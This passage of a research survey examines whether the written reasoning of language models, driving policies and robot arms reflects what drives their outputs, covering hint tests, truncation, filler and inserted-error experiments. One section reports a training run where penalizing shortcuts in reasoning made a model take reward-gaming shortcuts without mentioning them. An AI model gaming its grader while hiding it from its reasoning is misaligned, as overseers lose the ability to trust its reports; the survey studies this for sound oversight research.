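Young also measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. His hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the rule for counting a mention. Anyone running the test on robots will have to make the same choices.

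### Training that removes the mention but not the behavior

Developers can also make a model's traces less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, and the model found them with no planted hint.

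According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report on a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

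Developers of driving policies also grade written reasoning, as NVIDIA does with Alpamayo. If a grader marks down a trace for a weak reason, such as that the car was already slowing, the policy could learn to give a better-sounding reason without changing how it drives. Google's result makes this a plausible risk for robot policies, although it comes only from a language model.

### Cues in the image

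Robot policies receive much of their input as images, so tests on models that answer questions about pictures are a closer precedent. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) reports such tests and defines a bias as an input feature that systematically influences a model's prediction in ways unrelated to the actual answer.

Their main experiment used 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a colored box, was closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the correct answer and one with the same cue pointing to the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the versions measures how much the cue matters. Text cues included a written hint, asterisks around one option and the order of the options. Image cues included a hint written into the picture, a thicker box around one object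 and the left-right arrangement of the objects.

Balasubramanian and colleagues then took the questions on which the cue had changed the answer and had GPT-4.1 sort the traces by whether they openly relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or did not mention it. Only open reliance counted as faithful.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues far more often than ordinary vision-language models or models that had learned to reason by imitating written examples. Those two groups almost never mentioned a cue, however strongly it affected them. Even the best models mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the side an object was on.

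Two sets of photographs with natural biases suggest why models mention some cues more than others. When the models classified birds as water birds or land birds, the background influenced their answers, and every model's traces cited this influence at a significant rate. When they judged whether a celebrity's hair was blond, the person's gender influenced their answers. Many traces mentioned gender, but no model's traces cited it as an influence. Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that models mention a cue when using it seems reasonable, but say they do not yet have a theory that explains the difference.

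They also found traces in which the model reasoned correctly to one answer and then abruptly gave the other. These traces were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so an overseer can treat them as a sign that something unmentioned influenced the answer. They were rarer with image cues, where the overseer would need the warning most.

If these results carry over, most robot policies should rarely mention what biases them, because they usually learn to write traces by imitation and many of the features that could mislead them are visual. A robot's trace would be inconsistent if it supported a left turn and the robot then turned right.

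### The car's own motion as a shortcut

Driving already has a biasing feature, so researchers don't have to plant one. A car's current speed and recent path largely determine where it will be in the next few seconds, whatever is in front of it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether driving policies plan from these inputs while writing traces about the scene.

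Song and colleagues built the DriveMind dataset from about 50,000 moments in the nuPlan recordings. Each sample contains images from eight cameras at a single moment and text giving the car's speed, its positions and velocities over the previous three seconds, and a navigation point on the road ahead. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning traces. It was given the path that the human driver went on to take, but the prompt told it to sound predictive and not to cite the future. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, to write a trace followed by the car's positions and velocities for the next three seconds.

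To find out which inputs mattered, they trained further versions with parts of the data missing. They tested each version on 14 kinds of nuPlan scenario, in open loop and in closed loop with traffic that did not react to the car.

| Images | Trace | Motion and navigation inputs | Open-loop score, 3 s | Closed-loop score, 3 s | ADE, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | all | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
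| yes | no | all | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| no | no | all | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| yes | yes | no past path | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| yes | yes | no past path or speed | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| yes | yes | none | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

A policy that had no visual input and wrote no reasoning scored 92.92 in open loop, slightly more than the full policy. Removing the past path lowered the full policy's score by about 10 points, and removing speed as well lowered it by another 25. Removing navigation too made little further difference. The results were similar with a second vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6.

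The pattern was the same in difficult scenes. During lane changes, the blind policy scored 92.40 in open loop and the full policy 92.33. With images and reasoning but without the motion and navigation inputs, the score was 27.48. A lane change that has already begun is obvious from the recent path, but it can be hard to recognize in images from a single moment.

Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and does not cause the plan. Part of the evidence has a simpler explanation. A still image does not show how fast the car is moving. In three seconds, the car will travel 15 meters at 5 meters per second and 30 meters at 10 meters per second. A policy without speed could not tell which distance to plan for, so it was bound to do badly even if it reasoned perfectly about everything else.

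The blind policy's high score is also partly due to the benchmark. In open loop, the past path comes from the human driver. If that driver had begun to brake for a pedestrian, the past path includes the braking, and a policy can continue it without seeing the pedestrian. The closed-loop score has eight components, including collisions, progress and comfort, but none penalizes running a red light. Removing the motion and navigation inputs lowered the score by 13 points in closed loop, compared with 38 in open loop.

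*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) also argues that comparing separately trained policies shows whether learning to write traces improves planning, but cannot show whether a particular policy's path depends on the trace it has just written.

### Replacing the decision

Song and colleagues also altered the text of a single trained policy. They replaced the overall driving decision at the end of its traces with an incompatible one from another scene, kept the images the same, and let the policy continue from the altered text. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39, and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17.

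However, the scoring method hides small effects because each scenario passes or fails on a few generous thresholds. For a three-second path, a time step counts as a miss only if the predicted position is ever more than six meters from the recorded one, and the scenario fails outright only if more than 30% of its time steps are misses. A replaced decision could move the path by two meters without affecting the score.

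But the policy cannot have fully followed the new decisions. A car braking at 4 meters per second squared from 10 meters per second would stop after 12.5 meters, instead of covering 30 meters in three seconds. If the policy had regularly followed decisions like that, its scores would have fallen sharply. The experiment therefore rules out strong control by the final decision, though the decision may still have a weak influence on the path.

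The DriveMind policy outputs a path but no separate command, so its result agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding for paths, which changed far less than commands in their replacement experiment.

### Where the policy attends

Song and colleagues next measured attention in a version of the policy trained further with reinforcement learning. They calculated what share of the attention from the planned path's tokens went to each earlier part of the input and output. In the final layer, 27.0% went to the motion and navigation inputs, 19.4% to the trace, 1.8% to the images and nearly all the rest to other text. While the policy was writing its trace, the images received 11.5%.

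The figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. In the middle layers, the trace received more attention than the motion and navigation inputs (21.1% compared with 17.9%). But the trace is much longer than the list of speeds and positions, so each of its words received less attention than these totals suggest. Attention is also only indirect evidence of influence, because a network can attend to a word without the word changing the output. The low share for the images is easier to interpret, since it fits the blind policy's high score.

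### Falsifying the car's motion

More direct evidence comes from changing the numbers themselves. In the offset probe, Song and colleagues added a small sideways velocity to the speed given in the text. They left the images alone, so the policy could still see how the car was positioned in its lane. They then measured how far the end of the planned path moved and divided this by how far the false velocity alone would have carried the car:

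ratio = ‖p − p̃‖ / (δ × v × T).

Here p and p̃ are the endpoints before and after the change, v is the car's speed, δ is the sideways velocity as a fraction of that speed, and T is the length of the plan in seconds. The ratio would be 0 for a policy that ignored the false number and 1 for one that treated it as true.

If the car is traveling at 10 meters per second and the experimenter adds a 10% offset, the sideways velocity in the text becomes 1 meter per second, which implies a shift of 3 meters over three seconds. A ratio of 2 means the planned endpoint moved twice that far, 6 meters, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

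Across 300 scenarios, a 2% offset moved the endpoint 0.55 meters on average, with an average ratio of 1.00. A 10% offset moved it 5.89 meters on average, with an average ratio of 2.17. GPT-4o, which Song and colleagues prompted to plan without any driving training, had a ratio of 1.35 at the 10% offset.

Song and colleagues treat ratios above 1 as a sign of instability, but these ratios may have a more ordinary explanation. Cars seldom slide sideways, so a sideways velocity in recorded data may usually mean the car is turning, and a policy that has learned this would plan to turn further. Even so, a policy that relied on its view of the road should have steered back toward its lane.

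The traces in the published examples did not change to match the new plans. In one example, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. When the experimenters gave the policy a false velocity, it still wrote that the car should stay stopped, but it planned a swerve to the side.

Song and colleagues trained a version of the policy with an added reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians that mattered in each scene. Its traces then mentioned more than 70% of them, but its ratio at a 10% offset was still 1.99. A reviewer reading only the traces would see an improvement, even though the plans depended on the reported velocity almost as much as before.

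The mirrored-history probe produced the clearest contradiction. Song and colleagues kept the car's current state and images the same but flipped the sideways part of its past path, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. Two policies consistently reversed the direction of their planned maneuvers. The researchers manually inspected outputs from the one that writes explicit traces, and in every sample they tested, the trace contradicted the plan. For instance, the trace would correctly support a left turn, but the policy would plan a right turn.

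This is the closest the DriveMind experiments come to the hint test. Changing one input changed the output, and the trace gave a reason that could not explain the new output. The mismatch also shows that the policy was not following its written decision in those cases. However, the flipped path conflicts with both the car's current velocity and the images, and these inputs would not occur together on a real road. We therefore can't infer from this test how much the trace contributes when the inputs agree.

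### When silence about speed is unfaithful

Unlike a professor's opinion, the car's speed is something a good driver should use. It does not fit Balasubramanian and colleagues' definition of a bias, because it is related to the correct answer. Most readers also would not want every trace to begin with it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that even on text questions, a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a model may mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. Manalu and colleagues likewise caution that a missing factor does not settle whether the reasoning is faithful.

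DriveMind's traces sometimes mention speed. A training example printed in the paper includes the fact that the car is slightly above the speed limit and refers to its recent changes in velocity. Song and colleagues do not report how often the trained policies mention speed, so their results include no equivalent of Young's faithfulness rate.

A better criterion is whether the trace attributes a choice to something else when speed or past motion determined it. A car approaching a crosswalk at 10 meters per second might produce the trace "slow down for the pedestrian". If the pedestrian determines whether the car brakes, and the speed determines only how long the braking takes, omitting the speed doesn't make the trace unfaithful. But if the car has been slowing for the past second and the policy is simply extending this motion, the car would brake even if the crosswalk were empty. The trace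 is then unfaithful, because it would lead an overseer to expect the car to keep going when nobody is there.

Two experiments can show whether the trace was brief or unfaithful. One removes the pedestrian and keeps the car's motion data, and the other changes the motion data and keeps the pedestrian. If the braking depends on the pedestrian, the trace was brief. If it depends only on the motion data, the trace was unfaithful. The mirrored-history probe is a version of the second experiment for turning, and its result suggests that traces are unfaithful about direction. For braking, the red-light example is suggestive, but it is only one case.

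Manalu and colleagues carried out the first experiment on two Alpamayo models and on AutoVLA, a driving policy that outputs its path as tokens. When a trace named an object as the reason for an action, they erased that object from the camera images, along with its shadows and reflections. They then had the policy write a new trace and plan a new path, keeping the car's past motion the same. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. From these edits and separate changes to the text, they conclude that the policies' reasoning is only weakly coupled to their driving. Other researchers have tested Alpamayo with blurred images.

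Keeping the past motion fixed makes such results harder to interpret. The car may have been slowing because the policy detected the pedestrian a second earlier. If the experimenter erases the pedestrian but leaves the slowing in the record, the input still contains evidence of the pedestrian, so a policy that reasons well might keep braking for a moment.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining an object as causally active if its absence throughout the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. By that standard, the pedestrian did cause the braking, even if the policy's latest plan only continued it. A trace can therefore be right about the maneuver as a whole and wrong about how the policy produced the latest step. An accident investigator may care mainly about the maneuver, but rewriting the trace to stop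 the car works only if the text affects that step.

Even the more generous reading fails in an open-loop test, because the recorded slowing was a person's response to the pedestrian. A policy that continues the slowing and then cites the pedestrian is explaining that person's decision rather than its own.

Chembu and colleagues also tested whether policies that can name the relevant objects respond to them when driving. They asked ten driving policies and three general vision-language models causal questions, and compared planned paths with reference paths for altered scenes. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Across models, accuracy on the questions was not statistically related to accuracy on the paths. So a policy's ability to explain what matters in a scene is poor evidence that its motion responds to the same things.

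### A planted hint for a robot

No published study appears to have run the complete planted-hint test on a robot policy that writes reasoning. That test involves planting an irrelevant cue, confirming that it changes the motion, and counting how often the trace acknowledges it. DriveMind's probes instead change inputs that a driver should use, and Manalu and colleagues remove objects that the trace already names.

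The closest work on robot arms is *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026), a benchmark of how policies follow visual cues. Earlier researchers drew sketches, marks and paths on a robot's images to tell it what to do, but they mostly measured whether it completed the task. That measure does not show whether a failure came from missing the cue, misunderstanding it or executing the motion badly. Following a cue is one part of the hint test, which also checks whether the trace gives the cue as a reason.

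LIBERO's Spatial suite, with its two identical bowls, would be convenient for trying both. An experimenter could place a colored sticker beside the wrong bowl, run the policy with and without it, and keep the cases in which the arm switched bowls. The choice of bowl is discrete, so Young's rule for counting influenced answers would apply almost unchanged. For a driving path, the experimenter would need to decide how large a shift counts as influence. If the policy generates motion from random noise, the experimenter would have to use the same noise in both runs or average over many runs.

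Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment is harder. Embodied chain-of-thought policies like that of Zawalski and colleagues write in a fixed format, which has no place to state that a sticker influenced the choice of bowl. A low rate of acknowledgment might reflect this format more than a tendency to leave out influential cues. The experimenter could instead check whether the trace names the bowl the arm reaches for. If the trace switches bowls along with the arm, the sticker may have acted through the written plan, and overwriting the plan would test this. If the trace still names the correct bowl while the arm reaches for the other, the sticker has steered the arm without acting through the written choice.

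## Truncation and deletion: does the motion depend on having the reasoning?

Planting a cue tests whether something outside the trace steers the robot. Researchers can also test the trace directly by deleting part of it. If a policy produces the same motion without half of its reasoning, the motion did not depend on that half, at least in that situation.

### Cutting a language model's trace short

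In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues introduced the truncation test, which they call early answering. They gave a chat model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and each time asked the model for its most likely answer given the remaining text. They plotted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace.

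Write m(f) for the share of matching answers when the model has a fraction f of the trace. The area over the curve, or AOC, is the space between this curve and the top of the plot:

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(f) df.

If the model has settled on its answer before the first sentence, every cut gives the same answer and the AOC is 0. The later the answer settles, the larger the AOC. Lanham and colleagues calculated it separately for traces of each length, then averaged the results, giving common lengths more weight. Five of the eight tasks show the range:

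| Task | AOC | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. The AOC did not track how much the reasoning improved accuracy. Traces barely helped on LogiQA, which had the second-highest AOC, and they lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, even though the model depended on them more there than on four tasks where they helped. A model can therefore depend on reasoning that does not improve its accuracy.

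To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues counted how often the answer changed when they removed the whole trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, answers also changed less often for larger models and for easier sums. A model that can solve a problem in one pass has little use for the written steps. If this carries over to robots, a policy may depend less on its trace as it gets better at a task, and truncation results may no longer hold after retraining.

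When deleting the trace changes the answer, the cause may be the lost computation rather than the lost words. Every extra token gives the network more computation before it answers, which it could use for work that the text does not show. The filler test checks this by replacing the trace with a string of ellipses, in this case up to the length of the longest trace. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some, including TruthfulQA, so extra length alone did not help this model.

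Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models settle on an answer earlier when questions are easier, which fits the differences between tasks. But the models that Cox and colleagues (2026) tested seldom needed their trace, yet often followed a mistake in it. These models would have a low AOC even though their trace can sway them, because truncation measures only whether a model needs its trace.

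### The same test on a motion

To run the test on a robot policy, an experimenter records an image, the full reasoning trace that the policy writes for it and the motion that follows. The experimenter then keeps only the first k of the trace's n steps, inserts the marker that normally starts the motion, and has the policy generate a new motion with the same image, robot state and random noise. The experimenter repeats this for every k from 0 (no reasoning) to n (the full trace).

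Two motions almost never match exactly, so the experimenter has to measure distance in place of agreement. One option is the ADE with the full-trace path as the reference. Call this distance d_k for the motion after k steps. It reaches zero when k = n, provided that the self-splice control works. The text curve rises to full agreement while this one falls to zero, so the counterpart of the area over the curve is the area under it:

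A = (1/n) × (d₀/2 + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_{n−1} + d_n/2).

In this invented example, a car approaches a parked van and its policy writes four sentences: the road is straight, a van is blocking the lane, the lane to the left is clear, and the car should steer left around the van. The table gives made-up distances for three imaginary policies.

| Sentences kept | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
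| 0 | 1.6 m | 1.6 m | 0.1 m |
| 1 | 1.6 m | 1.6 m | 0.1 m |
| 2 | 1.2 m | 1.6 m | 0.1 m |
| 3 | 0.4 m | 1.6 m | 0.1 m |
| 4 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Area | 1.0 m | 1.4 m | 0.09 m |

Policy C drives almost the same path with or without its reasoning. Policy A adjusts its path as the relevant facts appear. Policy B's path changes only in response to the final sentence, as it would if the policy were copying its conclusion. The shape of the curve is more informative than the area, because Policy B has the largest area and that number alone can make it look the most dependent on its reasoning.

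Cutting the reasoning at one moment also affects only the next motion. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that one step of a written plan usually spans many action chunks, so it is only weakly connected to the chunk needed now. They use this to argue for replacing text with continuous internal states, but it also matters for testing text. Suppose the plan is to put a bowl in a drawer and then close the drawer. Deleting the plan while the arm is reaching for the bowl might change nothing at first, but the arm might later leave the drawer open. To catch this, the experimenter would need to keep the trace off for the whole attempt.

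The main studies of robot policies that skip their reasoning do not plot such a curve. They compare full reasoning traces with no reasoning, and they report how often the robot succeeds, not how much its motion changes.

### Training a policy to act without its trace

Roboticists have mostly removed reasoning traces to save time. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), a policy that wrote full traces chose about one action per second, while the same architecture without traces chose three or four. Chen and colleagues wanted to know why reasoning helps robots and whether a policy could keep the benefit without writing out any reasoning.

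In one of their methods, reasoning dropout, they picked a random number between zero and the number of steps in each annotated training sample's trace, and removed that many steps. The policy learned to write the remaining steps, followed by the action. Some samples had no reasoning left, so the policy also learned to go straight from image to action. At run time, the user can start the output with either the reasoning marker or the action marker.

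A second method, reasoning pre-training, first trains the network to write traces from images, then trains it on actions alone. No trace precedes its actions, either in training or in use.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on LIBERO-90 with a one-billion-parameter policy, and on a real robot arm with the larger OpenVLA.

| Training | Trace at run time | Success, LIBERO-90 | Success, real arm |
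|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | no | 82.0% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning pre-training | no | 87.1% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout | no | 89.4% | 60.4% |
| Full embodied chain of thought | yes | 90.8% | 77.5% |

In simulation, the trace made almost no difference at run time. Success averaged 76.6% with full reasoning and 76.4% with dropout across the standard tasks and two harder variants with moved objects and added clutter. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for the network to memorize the reasoning, since the plan and the object names hardly vary within a task.

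On the real arm, switching off the trace lowered success by 17 points, well beyond the standard errors of four to five points on each figure. This is a true deletion test because the last two rows come from the same network. Many moments in the training recordings had no annotation, so the policy that Zawalski and colleagues released had already learned to act both with and without a trace, and Chen and colleagues only had to switch it off.

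These results also help explain Zawalski and colleagues' 28-point gain, which could have come from learning to reason or from writing a trace before each action. In Chen and colleagues' trials, the reasoning policy outperformed one trained only on actions by 27 points, and about 10 of those points remained when the trace was off. With around 111 trials per policy, those 10 points are uncertain, but the rest of the gain clearly required the trace.

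The loss varied by task. When the arm had to reach for an unfamiliar object, such as a wrench or a ketchup bottle, success fell from 66.7% to 22.2%. When the target was on a raised surface, it fell from 58.3% to 25.0%. On two of three tasks involving left and right, success did not fall. Each task had only about nine trials on average, so the individual figures are rough. But the pattern is consistent with partial mediation. Without a trace, the arm mostly failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle, and the missing text would have given the object's outline or a reason to move higher.

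### Filler for robots

Chen and colleagues also ran a version of the filler test. They trained policies with between 50 and 350 meaningless tokens in place of the trace, then tested them with 100, 200 or 300. Their average success was about four points lower than that of the policy trained only on actions. Unfamiliar input might explain the language model's drop, but it cannot explain this one, because these policies had seen filler throughout training.

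The filler test would not detect a robot policy using its words as a scratchpad for computation that a reader would not recognize. When a network writes a real trace, it feeds each word back in as input, so it can store an intermediate result and build on it. It cannot do this with identical filler tokens, so a policy could still depend on its words in this way. Chen and colleagues' result shows only that added length did not help a small policy.

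### Not needing the text, but still following it

*Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy with three modes, which the user selects with a word in the prompt. In act mode, the policy outputs motion directly. In think mode, it writes a reasoning trace first. In follow mode, it carries out detailed instructions from someone else, such as to move left. Half of the training samples used think mode, and a quarter used each of the other two.

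They compared the modes on three of the hardest tasks in ClevrSkills, a simulated benchmark in which an arm places and stacks objects. The policy performed similarly in act and think modes, so deleting the trace made little difference. The researchers then replaced some of the policy's own traces with text from an oracle, a program that can solve the task, and performance improved. This shows that the text could influence the motion even though the policy didn't need it, as was also true of Cox and colleagues' language models.

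On a real arm, the hybrid policy succeeded in 63% of attempts without writing a trace, compared with 41% for OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations. In LIBERO, it improved on its baseline mainly in the Goal suite (from 91.4% to 96.2%) and the Long suite (from 84.8% to 89.4%). The advantage disappeared when both policies started from a network already trained on large amounts of robot data. Learning to reason may therefore partly make up for a lack of robot experience. Mazzaglia and colleagues expect tasks that require memory or more advanced reasoning to still benefit from a trace at run time.

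*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, scales up the same idea. Its policy, ERVLA, trained on 978,743 robot recordings with written reasoning, which was removed from a random half of the samples. After training, ERVLA acts without generating any reasoning. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, wording and layout of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 86.9% of the time, while a version that never trained on reasoning succeeded 70.8% of the time. On VLABench, a harder benchmark of language understanding, the figures were 53.2% and 40.9%.

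The paper does not compare ERVLA with its own trace on and off, so these gains show that reasoning is useful as training data but not whether the trace can steer the policy. A separate experiment used a simpler policy that writes a trace and then its action tokens, and varied which parts of the trace the policy learned to write. The baseline success rate on VLABench was 19.0%. Adding a description of the next movement raised it by 4.1 points, and adding a predicted gripper path raised it by 4.8. Adding only a goal, a plan or an explanation lowered it by about one point. Ganai and colleagues similarly found that short movement phrases predict the action better than explanations do. However, each variant was a new policy, so the comparison shows which text is useful to learn but doesn't test which text a trained policy depends on.

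The Xiaomi team argues that writing a trace at run time can do harm, because an error in the text carries over into the action tokens. If so, deleting the trace could raise the success rate of a policy that had been following its text closely, so success rate would be a misleading measure of dependence. The distance between the motions with and without the trace would still show that the motion depended on the text.

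### Three readings of an unchanged motion

If a policy's motion stays the same after its trace is deleted, the policy may have learned to produce the text alongside its motion without any benefit to the motion. Or learning to write traces may have improved the network's internal representations, so that the benefit is now in its weights and the policy no longer has to write anything. The task may also never have required reasoning, as with the science questions that Lanham and colleagues' model answered equally well with or without a chain of thought.

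Researchers can separate these readings by comparing the policy with a second one trained on the same recordings without traces, and by repeating the deletion on tasks where the second policy performs poorly.

| Comparison | Decoration | Benefit in the weights | Task too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the trace, original tasks | no change | no change | no change |
| Train without traces, then run both policies without one | equal | policy trained with traces does better | equal |
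| Delete the trace, harder tasks | no change | little change if training covered them | performance drops |

A single experiment could cover the whole table. The experimenter would train one policy with reasoning dropout and another only on actions, then run the first with and without its reasoning trace. They would sort the tasks by the action-only policy's success rate and record the motions as well as the outcomes.

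In Chen and colleagues' work on LIBERO-90, the policy trained with reasoning dropout beat the one trained only on actions by seven points without generating any reasoning at run time, which suggests that the benefit is in the weights. Reasoning pre-training also improved performance, and that gain cannot have come from text at run time either. On the more varied real-world tasks, deleting the reasoning lowered success, so the network had absorbed only part of what its traces provided. In DriveMind, by contrast, the version trained without reasoning scored as well as the full policy, so the likelier explanations are that the reasoning was decorative or that the benchmark doesn't require it.

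The distinction matters to someone who reads traces for safety. Decorative text may be unrelated to what the robot is about to do. If the benefit is in the weights, the trace and the motion may draw on the same internal representation of the scene, so the text could be a useful warning even though deleting it changes nothing. An overseer still could not assume that editing the text would redirect the robot. Mazzaglia and colleagues' oracle experiment shows that checking this requires a test with altered text.

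### When an empty trace misleads

If a policy was trained with a trace before every action, deleting the trace gives it an input unlike anything in its training data, and its motion may get worse for that reason alone. Lanham and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the small drops in accuracy they saw with filler text.

Deleting the trace also gives the policy a strange input, which makes an unchanged motion easier to interpret than a changed one. If the motion stays the same, the policy evidently did not need the trace in that situation. If the motion changes, either the missing text or the strange input could be the cause. Half-finished traces pose the same difficulty, and a robot policy with a fixed output format may handle them worse than a chat model that can take another question.

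Reasoning dropout includes empty traces in training, so an empty trace at test time is familiar to the policy. In their smaller experiments, the Xiaomi researchers did this by keeping the reasoning block but leaving it empty. Chen and colleagues' version also trains the policy on partial traces, so it would be a good candidate for a truncation curve. But dropout changes the policy being tested by training it to act without its reasoning. Finding that such a policy doesn't need its trace is therefore little evidence about a policy that has always reasoned first.

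The policy on Chen and colleagues' real arm falls between these cases, because it learned to act without a trace only where annotations were missing. Some of its 17-point loss may reflect too little training without traces. The pre-trained policy's result supports this: it reached 69.4% without ever writing a trace before acting, nine points more than the reasoning policy with its trace switched off.

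When a policy has always reasoned before acting, the experimenter can replace the text of its reasoning trace instead of removing it. If gibberish of the same length hurts performance as much as an empty trace, but a sensible trace from another scene hurts it less, the policy depends at least partly on having normal-looking text before it acts. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA with no trace, with gibberish, and with more carefully altered reasoning.

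## Inserted errors: does a robot arm follow altered reasoning?

Researchers can delete a reasoning trace to see whether a policy needs it, or edit the trace to see whether the policy follows it. If someone changes the object named in a robot's reasoning and the arm reaches for the new object, the text has influenced the arm's movement. Two research groups have run such tests on the same policy, DeepThinkVLA, and their results appear to conflict.

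### One mistake in a language model's trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of a trace so that it contained a mistake. They deleted everything after that sentence, let the original model continue, and checked whether its answer changed. One algebra question asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those people own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

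Inserted mistakes changed answers more often than truncation did on all eight tasks. On algebra problems, the area over the curve was 0.52 for mistakes and 0.44 for truncation. On the easier science questions, it was 0.07 for mistakes and 0.02 for truncation. Some of the increase may be random variation, since the model wrote a new continuation each time, and some may come from mistakes that overrode an answer the model would have given without a reasoning trace.

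Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that a model follows mistakes inserted into its reasoning more often when the task is hard for it, and that difficulty mattered far more than the kind of mistake. They tested Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on questions it had first answered correctly. The inserted mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The mistakes were altered numbers in the math questions and altered claims in the others, so Jia and Mu also tried the opposite pairings. Altered claims misled the model in only 6.5% of cases on grade-school math, while altered numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic.

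If the answer stays the same after an error is inserted, the model may have ignored the error, or it may have noticed and corrected it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata inserted false facts, wrong steps and irrelevant text into the traces of nine reasoning models, using problems that all nine could solve. The models usually recovered, often after writing a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". Recovery could more than triple the length of the trace.

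DeepThinkVLA has no such opportunity, because it generates its motion directly after the altered trace. But like any robot policy, it can always work out the motion from the instruction and the image instead. Jia and Mu made their model continue directly from the mistake because asking for the answer in a new turn would have let it solve the question afresh.

### Swapping the object names

Trinh and colleagues altered DeepThinkVLA's traces by replacing object names. Their program looks for 29 names that occur in the LIBERO tasks, draws a random replacement for each one it finds, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. For the instruction to turn on the stove, one altered trace placed the cream cheese on the table, described its knob, and ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." The program altered every new trace, so the arm received wrong names throughout the attempt.

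The main experiment used LIBERO's Goal suite, where the robot cannot tell from the image which task to perform. Trinh and colleagues altered the instruction, the reasoning trace or both, and ran 600 attempts per condition. In every condition, an attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
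| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Correct trace inserted | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the trace can steer the arm. The instruction names the wrong objects in both, and the scene allows all ten goals. Inserting a correct trace still raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. The rate rose on every task, from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove but only from zero to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack. General disruption from editing the trace could not explain these gains, because it would not lead the arm to the right goal.

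The second row is more ambiguous. Wrong names in the trace lowered the success rate by 20.8 points even though the instruction was correct, but that figure doesn't show why an attempt failed. The arm may have gone for the object named in the trace, or the odd text may have made its movements worse.

### A prediction that failed

Before running the fourth condition, Trinh and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the trace, not the instruction, determines which object the arm uses. If so, a correct trace should almost make up for a wrong instruction. They predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal, but it was 38.0 points below.

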